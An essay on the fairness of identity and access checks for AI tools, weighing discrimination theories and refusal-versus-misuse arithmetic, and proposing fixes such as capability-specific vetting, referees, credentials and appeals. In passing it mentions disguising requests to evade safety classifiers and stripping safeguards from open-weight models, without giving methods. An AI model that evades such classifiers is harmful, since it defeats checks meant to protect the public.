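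The burden on a refused person depends on what else she can use. If she loses access to Claude, she may still be able to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best of these about a year behind the best closed models, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap at less than a year. That lag matters in competitive work, and running a large open model requires a powerful computer or another company's service.

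The last premise is the most important. If a fairer rule protects just as well, even a mild burden is unnecessary, and the company should switch to that rule. If there is no such rule, the critic can still argue that the protection is not worth the burden, as a claimant can under British law. That argument is harder to win because it requires comparing the harm of refusals with the harm of attacks that may never happen.

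### What makes an unequal burden wrong

Philosophers disagree about why unequal effects matter when nobody intended them. Suppose a company, without ever considering ethnicity, adopts an identity check that accepts only passports and driving licences. The check rejects 7% of one ethnic group and 2% of everyone else.

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that there is a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner's violence makes her more likely to die. The insurer did not commit the violence, but uses it as a reason to make her still worse off. In another, an employer rejects an applicant whose skills are poor because their school was unjustly underfunded. Hellman thinks the employer also compounds an injustice, because it bases its decision on a direct effect of one.

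Among people who fail an identity check, Hellman's view applies most clearly to a refugee whose own government will not renew her passport. Someone who cannot afford a licence because employers discriminated against him is more like the applicant from the underfunded school. A student who never bothered to learn to drive has suffered no injustice, so he has no complaint under the principle, though Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. The company will rarely know which of these people it is refusing. Hellman answers that good evidence of past injustice is enough to give it a reason to avoid compounding that injustice, and that stronger evidence makes the reason stronger.

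Other reasons can outweigh the duty to avoid compounding injustice. Hellman thinks a woman may leave a violent partner even if his violence results from abuse he suffered, because staying would put her at risk. Her 2017 paper, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, builds on a 1969 court ruling against a seniority system that kept Black paper workers out of better jobs. The passage she quotes makes an exception for what "safety and efficiency require". She could therefore accept an identity check that prevents serious harm, but not one that is merely called a safety measure.

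Sophia Moreau, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as equals, and that it can fail in three ways. In *Indirect Discrimination*, she applies all three to neutral rules.

- **Subordination.** A rule can help keep a group in a lower position by ignoring its needs. A list of accepted documents might do this if everyone who wrote it had a passport.
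- **Lost freedom.** People should be able to make certain choices without always having to count a trait such as race as a cost. A transgender woman who must reveal her former name to use a chatbot has lost some of this freedom, even if she passes.
- **Denial of a basic good.** This is something a person needs in order to be, and be seen as, an equal member of society. Moreau's example is clean water, which many Indigenous communities in Canada lack. Access to one chatbot is not comparable while there are good substitutes, but access to AI in general could become a basic good if most jobs required it.

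In *The Moral Seriousness of Indirect Discrimination*, Moreau argues that a well-intentioned rule can still wrong people, and that indirect discrimination often involves negligence. She discusses a Canadian police rule that required every officer to wear a Stetson hat with the dress uniform, which excluded Sikhs who wear turbans. The police probably wanted to preserve a tradition and gave little thought to the rule's effects. On her view, an AI company that requires a passport without ever asking who lacks one is open to the same criticism. But she treats whether a rule wrongs someone as separate from whether it is justified all things considered, so she could still accept the passport check if the danger were great enough.

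Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political philosopher at Aarhus University, focuses on harm and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, gives special weight to harm suffered by people who are already badly off. In *Why ‘Indirect Discrimination’ Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept*, he denies that indirect discrimination is wrong in itself, partly because of the levelling-down objection. The company could remove the gap by refusing 7% of everyone. If the gap were unjust in itself, this would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would exclude many more people and might help nobody. He would therefore ask how much refused people lose and how badly off they already are.

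The objection is weaker when people compete, because the burdened group might gain if its rivals lost the tool too. It still applies fully when people use the tool for something that doesn't involve competition, such as learning a language.

Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that unequal effects alone are discrimination. On his view, a company discriminates only if a person's trait is among its reasons for treating her worse, so this identity check would not be discrimination. If unequal effects were enough, he argues, a government would discriminate whenever it failed to increase school funding that would have helped disadvantaged children most. Cossette-Lefebvre replies in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2020) that people have strong intuitions that some neutral rules are discriminatory, though he agrees that a group's disadvantage must be balanced against other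 values.

This dispute is partly about the word "discrimination". Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that society should reduce inequalities along lines such as race because they feed stereotypes and concentrate disadvantage. He could therefore object to the identity check because it worsens such a pattern, without calling it discrimination.

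The theories differ most when a gap has an innocent cause. Suppose a second ethnic group also has a 7% refusal rate, but only because most of its members live on small islands where few people drive or travel abroad. Nobody has wronged them, so Hellman's principle does not apply. Lippert-Rasmussen would ask how poor they are and how much they lose. Eidelson would ask whether the refusals add to a wider pattern of ethnic inequality, whatever its history, and Moreau would ask whether the company had ignored their needs. None of these writers treats the gap alone as decisive, so they all need to know how much protection the check provides.

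### The cost of stopping one misuser

Suppose an identity check covers 10 million users, of whom 100 intend serious misuse. It stops 60 of them and refuses 3% of everyone else, about 300,000 people. That is 5,000 harmless people refused for each misuser stopped. If half of the 60 turn to another tool and do the same damage there, the check prevents 30 cases of misuse and refuses 10,000 harmless people for each one.

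The group with the 7% refusal rate makes up 20% of users, or 2 million people. The check refuses 140,000 of them and 160,000 of the other 8 million, so a fifth of users receive 47% of the refusals. If the check refused only 2% of this group too, 100,000 more people would have access.

The check does more good than harm if each misuser it actually stops would have caused more damage than 10,000 refusals cost. If a refusal costs the average person $50 in time and lost use, the threshold is $500,000 of damage per misuser. If a refusal costs $2,000 in lost work, the threshold is $20 million. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time and the number of refusals stays at 300,000.

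| Assumption | Cases of misuse prevented | Harmless people refused per case |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, with half switching tools | 30 | 10,000 |
| Nobody switches | 60 | 5,000 |
| Nine in ten switch | 6 | 50,000 |
| The check stops 20 misusers, not 60 | 10 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 users intend misuse, not 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 10 users intend misuse, not 100 | 3 | 100,000 |

Giving extra weight to the disadvantaged group changes the result much less. If each refusal in that group counts double, the total burden equals 440,000 ordinary refusals, and the burden per case rises from 10,000 to about 14,700. People who disagree about how much priority the worse off deserve may therefore still agree about the check. Disagreement about the check is more likely to come from different estimates of how common misuse is.

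The extra weight matters more when a company chooses between two checks that protect equally well. If the alternative refuses 4% of each group, it would turn away 400,000 people, 100,000 more than the original check, but only 80,000 of those 400,000 would be from the disadvantaged group. Someone who counts all refusals equally should prefer the original, while someone who thinks a refusal in the disadvantaged group is at least 2.7 times as bad as one in the other group should prefer the alternative.

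### How much misuse the checks prevent

No major AI company appears to have published an estimate of how much misuse its identity checks prevent. Anthropic says verification helps prevent abuse, and it reports millions of bans, but a ban shows that the company detected a violation, not that an identity check would have stopped it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts, without measured results, that a proposed scheme of know-your-customer checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power would deter misuse.

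Access restrictions probably prevent some misuse. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) acknowledges that a company that controls access can track how people use its model and cut them off. An identity check may also discourage people who would misuse a tool only if they could stay anonymous. These people never appear in the company's records, so a count of refused misusers would underestimate the benefit.

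But the paper also argues that restricting one tool does little once similar models are widely available, because models can leak and other developers can build their own. Open-weight models make switching easier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that developers of these models cannot see what people do with them and that malicious users can remove the safety features. It adds that the largest ones take expertise to run and modify, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. An identity check may therefore stop casual misusers more effectively than the people who could do the most damage, and the 60 misusers stopped in the example might be the 60 least dangerous.

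A check can still be useful when a misuser can switch to an open model. The open model may be several months or a year older, which could matter if only the newest models can help with an especially dangerous task. Some open models may also be hard to modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI deliberately retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and found that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. The report nevertheless calls the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards a key evidence gap.

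Substitute tools reduce both the burden of a restriction and the protection it provides. A company cannot easily claim that refused users lose little because other tools are just as good, and also that refused misusers will be unable to find another tool. But the two groups may differ in skill. A hacker can set up an open model on a rented server, while a pensioner without a passport may not know that such models exist. In that case, the check delays the hacker only briefly but places a lasting burden on the pensioner.

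The best controlled evidence is still the welfare experiment in Jharkhand, where fingerprint checks alone caused some households to lose part of their benefits and did not reduce theft. An AI check meant to keep banned users from returning might work better.

### When the burdened group also needs the protection

The people a restriction burdens may also suffer most from the misuse it prevents. Fraudsters may target recent immigrants who do not know how a bank or tax office normally contacts people. Women may want an ID check that makes it harder to produce fake sexual images of them, even in countries where fewer women than men have an ID. If so, removing the restriction to make access fairer could leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

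Eidelson's example of mortgage lending supports this reply. Suppose a bank relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get loans, but many of the new borrowers default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. The stricter criteria produced a larger racial gap in loan approvals but may have done less to entrench racial inequality.

Whether the reply succeeds for an identity check depends on whether the check saves the disadvantaged group more than its refusals cost them. Suppose each of the 30 misusers the check actually stops would have defrauded 100 people of $2,000 each, and half of the victims would have come from that group. The check then saves the group $3 million. It also refuses 140,000 of its members, so the group loses overall if the average refusal costs more than about $21. If each misuser would have defrauded 1,000 people, that threshold rises to about $214.

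A gain for the group as a whole may still be unfair to some of its members. A check may save one member from fraud while denying access to another who is poorer. A defender of the check should therefore show that the group suffers more of the harm, that the check prevents it, and that the benefits do not go mainly to members who were already better off.

### A small chance of catastrophe

Some misuse could be far worse than fraud. If a misuser used AI to start a pandemic that killed a million people, and an assessor valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. At $50 per refusal, the 10,000 refusals needed to prevent one case of misuse would cost $500,000. The check would be worthwhile if each misuser it stopped had more than a 1 in 20 million chance of causing the pandemic. Doubling the weight of refusals in the disadvantaged group would hardly change this conclusion.

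This is a strong argument for restricting tools that could help cause a catastrophe. It does not apply to a tool that adds nothing to what a misuser could already do, so it supports checks on particular capabilities, such as designing viruses, better than checks on ordinary accounts. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines wider access to AI for poorer countries with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

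The same arithmetic can justify much more than an identity check. Closing the service to everyone would stop the remaining 40 misusers, but it would also refuse another 9.7 million people, at a cost of $485 million. If half of those misusers switched to other tools, closure would prevent 20 more cases, at about $24 million each. On these figures, closure is worthwhile if each misuser has more than about a 1 in 400,000 chance of causing the pandemic. The argument therefore supports the check without also supporting closure only if the risk lies between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 400,000, and nobody can estimate such a risk that precisely. Anyone who thinks the risk is higher has to explain why the company should offer the tool at all.

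The calculation also assumes that the check is as likely to stop a potential mass murderer as a petty criminal. A person with the skill and patience to make a biological weapon can probably also get a passport or a stolen account. A check that stopped only 1 in 100 such people might still be worthwhile, but its defender would need to show that the danger was correspondingly greater.

### Restrictions that protect the user

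A restriction meant to protect the user, rather than other people, faces a further objection, because an adult can say that the risk is hers to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of banning women from a job that seems dangerous. Even if the ban makes women safer, it takes away some of their authority over their own lives because of their sex.

An exam meant to protect users from a chatbot's mistakes could apply the same rule to everyone and still have a similar effect. Suppose it refused 30% of people with little schooling and 5% of graduates. People with little schooling may also benefit most from the restriction, if they are more likely to believe false answers. That would be a good argument for the exam if they wanted the protection. But if most of them would rather use the chatbot and accept the risk, the exam overrides the judgment of those it refuses, while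 most graduates can decide for themselves.

This objection is weaker if the user cannot understand the risk, if she is in a crisis that impairs her judgment, or if her mistakes would hurt someone else. A nurse who trusts a false answer about a drug dose endangers her patient, so a hospital has good reason to test her before she uses the tool at work, but much less reason to stop her from using it to plan a holiday.

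Age checks combine both kinds of protection. They are paternalistic toward minors, which most people accept if the restriction really helps them. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor is restricted to protect someone else, so her burden is comparable to that of a harmless person who fails an identity check. But age checks may misjudge far fewer people for each person they correctly restrict. In an earlier invented example, a cautious age check misjudged one adult for every minor it found, compared with 5,000 harmless people for every misuser stopped here. If the adult loses only a few features and can prove her age easily, it may be reasonable to burden her in order to protect a child. The restriction is much harder to defend if she has no accepted document and loses her whole account.

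## How to shut out fewer people and keep the protection

A designer should first ask which parts of a tool need a check, because removing the unneeded checks means nobody is shut out by failing them. The designer can then work on making the remaining checks easier to pass.

### Restricting only the dangerous capability

Anthropic took this approach when it split one model into Fable, for general use, and Mythos, for vetted users. Classifiers check each request to Fable and flag those about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation or building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A request for help with a lease will rarely trigger them. People who need the restricted capabilities apply for vetting. Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations, but security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on cheaper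 models such as Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

In an earlier example, an identity check on 10 million users refused about 300,000 harmless people. If only 2% of users need the dangerous capability and the company checks only them, the same refusal rate shuts out about 6,000. The ratio between groups may stay the same, but far fewer people in each group lose access. The proposal to vet AI companies' foreign staff according to what they can access rests on the same idea.

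The protection now depends on the classifiers, and someone who wants to misuse the tool can try to disguise a request, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Stricter classifiers also block more harmless work. A biologist without an institution still can't use the part she needs.

### Accepting more kinds of evidence

Some capabilities will still need an identity check. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, let a provider accept several kinds of evidence, sorted by strength. Fair evidence includes a bank or mobile phone account whose provider checked the customer's identity. Strong evidence has a photo and comes from an issuer under public oversight. Superior evidence also contains digitally signed data that software can verify.

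| Assurance level | What the applicant needs | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of fair, strong or superior evidence | Automated sign-ups, invented identities |
| 2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong pieces, or one superior piece | Simple forgeries, stolen documents, targeted attacks |
| 3 | A session on site with a trained agent, and a biometric such as a face image | Advanced forgery and theft |

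At NIST's level 1, a pensioner who no longer drives could qualify without a photo ID. She would give her bank details and Social Security number, and the provider would check them against official or other reliable records. She would then prove the account is hers by reporting the amount of a tiny payment into it. A thief with her banking password could do the same, but level 1 is meant to limit large-scale attacks. That may be enough for ordinary Claude accounts, where checks mainly serve to stop banned users from returning. Level 1 still excludes people with no government identifier, such as some undocumented migrants, because NIST tells providers to collect one at every level.

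A company can also accept weaker evidence and add protection elsewhere. NIST gives the example of a payment app that audits transactions more strictly when its users lack the required documents. An AI company could monitor such users more closely, though the extra monitoring would fall on the same groups that the original check burdened.

In-person checks help people who have documents but no suitable phone, or whose faces the matching software misreads. Nextgov's *GSA to pilot face matching technology this summer for Login* (2024) describes a plan to let anyone using Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, choose to verify their identity at one of 18,000 post offices. Over 99% of Americans live within 10 miles of a post office. An AI company would need a similar partner in every country it serves, and people who cannot travel would need a home visit or a video call.

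### Referees and people who vouch

NIST recommends trusted referees, who are trained to decide unusual cases, for people whose identity documents do not fit the rules. One example is a woman whose licence shows the name she used before she married.

1. The automated check fails because the names differ, and the provider offers her a referee by video or in person.
2. She shows the licence and her marriage certificate.
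3. The referee compares her face with the photo and looks for signs of forgery or coercion.
4. The referee decides, and the provider records the evidence, the decision and the reason for any refusal.

A person without identity documents could have someone else vouch for them. NIST calls the person who vouches an applicant reference. For example, a shelter worker could confirm a homeless man's identity. The worker must first pass an identity check at least as strict as the man's, and the provider keeps a record of their relationship.

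An attacker could misuse either route by bribing a referee, using a deepfake on the video call or paying someone to vouch. NIST requires safeguards against dishonest staff and tells referees to ask for unexpected movements on camera. A company could also limit how many people one person may vouch for, but a low limit would prevent a shelter worker who serves hundreds from vouching for them all. Vouching also does little for a newcomer who knows nobody with an ID.

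NIST's guidelines set requirements for referees but do not measure how many people they help. Long waits for video calls in the American unemployment benefits system suggest that referees can be hard to reach. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, wants agencies to offer a video interview to anyone who prefers one (Biometric Update's *Governments' use of digital verification must ensure equal access to services*). People would then not have to fail an automated check first, but the queues would grow unless agencies hired more referees.

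### Why one repair rarely closes the gap

In the earlier two-stage example, 97% of group A and 85% of group B had an accepted document. Of those people, 98% in A and 95% in B then got through capture. If the company accepts more kinds of document and the share of B with an accepted one rises to 93%, B's pass rate becomes 93% × 95% = 88.4%. Its refusal rate falls from 19.3% to about 11.7%, which is still 2.4 times A's.

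| Repair | A refused | B refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 19.3% | 3.9 |
| More documents accepted | 4.9% | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Capture works as well for B as for A | 4.9% | 16.7% | 3.4 |
| Both | 4.9% | 8.9% | 1.8 |
| Both, and a referee admits half of those still without a document | 3.4% | 5.4% | 1.6 |

The first repair gives 800 more people in B an accepted document, but 40 of them then fail at capture. Another 700 still have no document. Each repair fixes only one cause, so the people it helps still have to pass the remaining steps.

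The table's figures also depend on the assumption that the longer list of documents helps nobody in A. If it raised A's document rate from 97% to 98.5%, A's refusal rate would fall to 3.5%, and B's would be 3.4 times as high. The company would then be admitting more people from both groups even though the ratio had barely changed, so it should not reject a repair because of the ratio alone.

### Credentials that prove one fact

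More documents do not help someone who has a passport but is afraid to upload it. The EU's age-verification app lets her prove that she is an adult without telling a website who she is:

1. She installs the app and scans a passport or national ID card.
2. The app obtains a digital statement of her age.
3. When a website asks, the app produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the statement is valid without revealing anything else.
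4. The website learns only whether she is old enough.

Websites cannot use proofs of age from the EU's age verification app to link a user's visits, according to ageverification.dev, the project's technical site. The European Commission wants member states to make age verification available by the end of 2026 (European Commission's *EU age verification*). They can offer the app on its own or inside the European Digital Identity Wallet, which holds digital versions of official documents (European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026)).

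Such a proof would help an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager, or a transgender woman whose passport shows a former name. But an older brother could lend his phone to a fourteen-year-old, and a website that cannot link proofs may not notice that fifty children are using the same phone to prove their age. The app also does not help people without an ID or a compatible phone. PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* points out that the app reaches only those who install it and depends on 27 national administrations. The Commission called the app "technically ready" in April 2026, but that does not show how many adults can complete the setup.

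An age proof does not stop a banned user from opening a new account. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a credential that might. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. Once she has the credential, she can prove to any website that she holds one, and each site sees a different pseudonym. If an AI company banned her pseudonym, she could not get a second credential from the same issuer, so the company could enforce the ban without knowing her name.

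She could still get a second credential from another issuer, or rent one from a stranger. Poor people would be most tempted to rent theirs out, and could then lose their access because of what the renter did. Regular renewal makes this harder. Who the scheme excludes depends on how the issuer checks people. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a separate study, describes a system that recognises the pattern of a person's iris. Such a system could include people without papers, but only if they agree to the scan.

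### A researcher's credential for several providers

Neither credential shows that a biologist has a good reason to use a restricted model. *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) proposes one that does, called KYR-Bio. A researcher submits her identity, purpose and evidence once, and a human reviewer decides what she may do. She receives a signed credential that lists the approved uses and an expiry date. When she presents it, an AI provider or DNA supplier checks that the signature is valid, that the issuer hasn't revoked the credential, that it belongs to her and that it covers her request. The provider never sees her full application.

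A credential shared across providers would help independent researchers most, because they now have to prove their legitimacy to each provider separately. Reviewers could accept alternative evidence and approve a narrower set of uses instead of refusing an unusual applicant. However, each provider would still apply its own policy, so one that distrusts people without an institution could keep refusing them. A mistaken approval would also give someone access to several tools at once, and the credential would not prevent an approved researcher from later misusing them.

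Chew built the prototype at a hackathon in April 2026. It handled all eight invented applicants as intended, including an independent researcher and a laboratory in the Global South, and passed 22 tests of the credential checks. Chew acknowledges that these results show the software follows its rules, but that real applicants might fare differently. Chew would add appeals and regular audits for disparate impact. The shared platforms suggested in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework would be a natural place to try the prototype.

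### Paying for the costs of a check

OpenAI has reduced one cost of joining Daybreak by arranging a discount on a pair of security keys. One key stays in a laptop, and the other is for backup and phones (OpenAI, *Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys* gives the price as $68, about half the retail price. In September 2026, Yubico, which makes the keys, extended the offer to ten more countries, of which only Egypt is in Africa (Yubico, 2026).

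OpenAI could go further by checking applicants' identities before they need a key, then sending free keys to approved applicants who cannot afford them. At $68 each, bundles for 10,000 people would cost $680,000, which is little compared with the $10 million in credits it has committed to security work. Some people would resell their keys, but a key gives no access until someone registers it to an approved account.

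Users could still lose free keys. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore an account with these protections, so a user who loses both keys and her other recovery methods is locked out. This is more likely to happen to someone who moves often or has nowhere safe to keep a spare. OpenAI could measure the effect of a subsidy by offering free keys to a random half of eligible applicants and comparing how many in each half finish.

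### Appeals with deadlines

Appeals correct mistakes that all the earlier fixes miss. NIST requires a process that people can find and track, with staff who can overrule the software. It calls for quick decisions but sets no deadline, and Anthropic has promised only to reply "as soon as we can" (Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*).

Anthropic's figures on appeals go back to 2024 and cover bans of every kind. The first row comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The ban counts in the other two rows come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The 2025 appeals figures come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces the company's data.

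| Period | Bans | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

The success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans roughly tripled in 2026. That figure alone doesn't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned different kinds of account. If staff reviewed a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed, Anthropic would also learn how often it wrongly bans people who never complain.

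A workable appeal for a failed identity check could have four steps:

1. The company tells the user which step she failed and which other evidence it accepts.
2. She can reply without logging in, in her own language.
3. A person who did not make the first decision answers within seven days.
4. If the company misses the deadline, she gets basic access until it decides.

The last step gives the company a reason to answer appeals on time, but spammers could flood it with appeals to win a few days of access. The company could limit temporary access to accounts with some history and exclude dangerous capabilities. Meeting the deadlines also requires staff. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals take about 66,000 hours, or the work of roughly 73 full-time reviewers over six months. A large AI company can afford that, but a small developer might need to share reviewers with others.

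### How lenders search for alternatives

Lenders look for less discriminatory alternatives by training many versions of a credit model, for instance by dropping a variable or changing its weight, and comparing how well each predicts default and how much approval rates differ between groups. Suppose the current model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and 4% of borrowers default. Another version approves 59% and 50%, and 4.1% default. The ratio of Black to white approval rates rises from 0.75 to 0.85, and the lender can decide whether that is worth the extra defaults.

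Comparing different versions of a check works well for age estimation and face matching, because a company can test them on volunteers whose ages and identities it knows. It works badly for document rules and professional vetting. Lenders have thousands of defaults to learn from, but if 100 of an AI tool's 10 million users intend serious misuse, a random sample of 10,000 users would include an average of 0.1 misusers, too few to show which of two document lists stops more misuse. Misusers also look for the easiest way in, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do under a new rule. Lenders and AI companies both lack data on people who never applied.

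An AI company can draw up several complete sets of access rules and test each in two ways. First, a panel that includes people without the usual documents applies for access, which shows whom each set refuses. Then hired attackers try to get in using forged documents, other people's faces and people paid to vouch for them. NIST recommends independent tests of this kind and requires different verification routes to give comparable assurance overall. The attackers' success rate shows whether a more generous set of rules is easier to defeat, but not how much real misuse a rule prevents.

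### A monitoring plan

A fix that worked in testing can fail when the vendor updates its software or the users change, so the company should keep records at every stage.

| Stage | What to log |
|---|---|
| Request | Why the company asked this user, and whether she started or left |
| Document | Type, issuing country, and reason for any failure |
| Capture | Phone model, number of attempts, and the step that failed |
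| Referee or in-person check | Waiting time, decision and reason |
| Appeal | Time to a decision, and the result |
| After admission | Later bans for misuse, by the route the user took |

NIST recommends counting people who fail separately from people who give up, and comparing groups using data the provider already has, such as region or age. It also suggests an adjusted failure rate that allows for suspected fraud. A company should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rates, because if its software wrongly flags members of one group for fraud more often, the adjustment will hide some of that group's false refusals.

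The company's records don't include people who never tried to open an account, so it can pay libraries, refugee organisations and disability groups to ask people whether they wanted the tool, what stopped them and what evidence they could have offered. It can also introduce a new check in randomly chosen regions first, as the researchers in Jharkhand did, and see whether fewer people from some areas open accounts. A one-question form for users who leave partway through signing up would show why some of them gave up.

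Twice a year, the company should publish the results for each stage by country, document type and phone model, along with the waiting times for referees and appeals. It should combine very small groups so that nobody can identify an individual. It should also report how often hired attackers succeeded, but not their methods.

Before it sees any results, the company should decide which ones will lead to a change. NIST already has a suitable limit for face matching, under which no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. The other thresholds below are suggestions.

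| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A group fails a software step over 25% more often than users as a whole | Fix or replace the software |
| A group's refusal rate is over 1.5 times another's and over 2 percentage points higher | Add another route or accept more evidence |
| More than a tenth of appeals miss the deadline | Hire reviewers and grant basic access meanwhile |
| Users admitted by one route are clearly more often banned for misuse | Audit those bans, then tighten the route if they were correct |
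| Hired attackers usually get past the check | Strengthen the check or remove it |

In the worked example, capture fails for 3.4% of all document holders and 5% of those in B, which is over the first threshold of about 4.3%. If the company accepted more documents and fixed the capture software, B's refusal rate would still be 1.8 times A's and 3.9 points higher, so the second threshold would still require action. Adding the referee would reduce the difference to 1.9 points, just below the second threshold.
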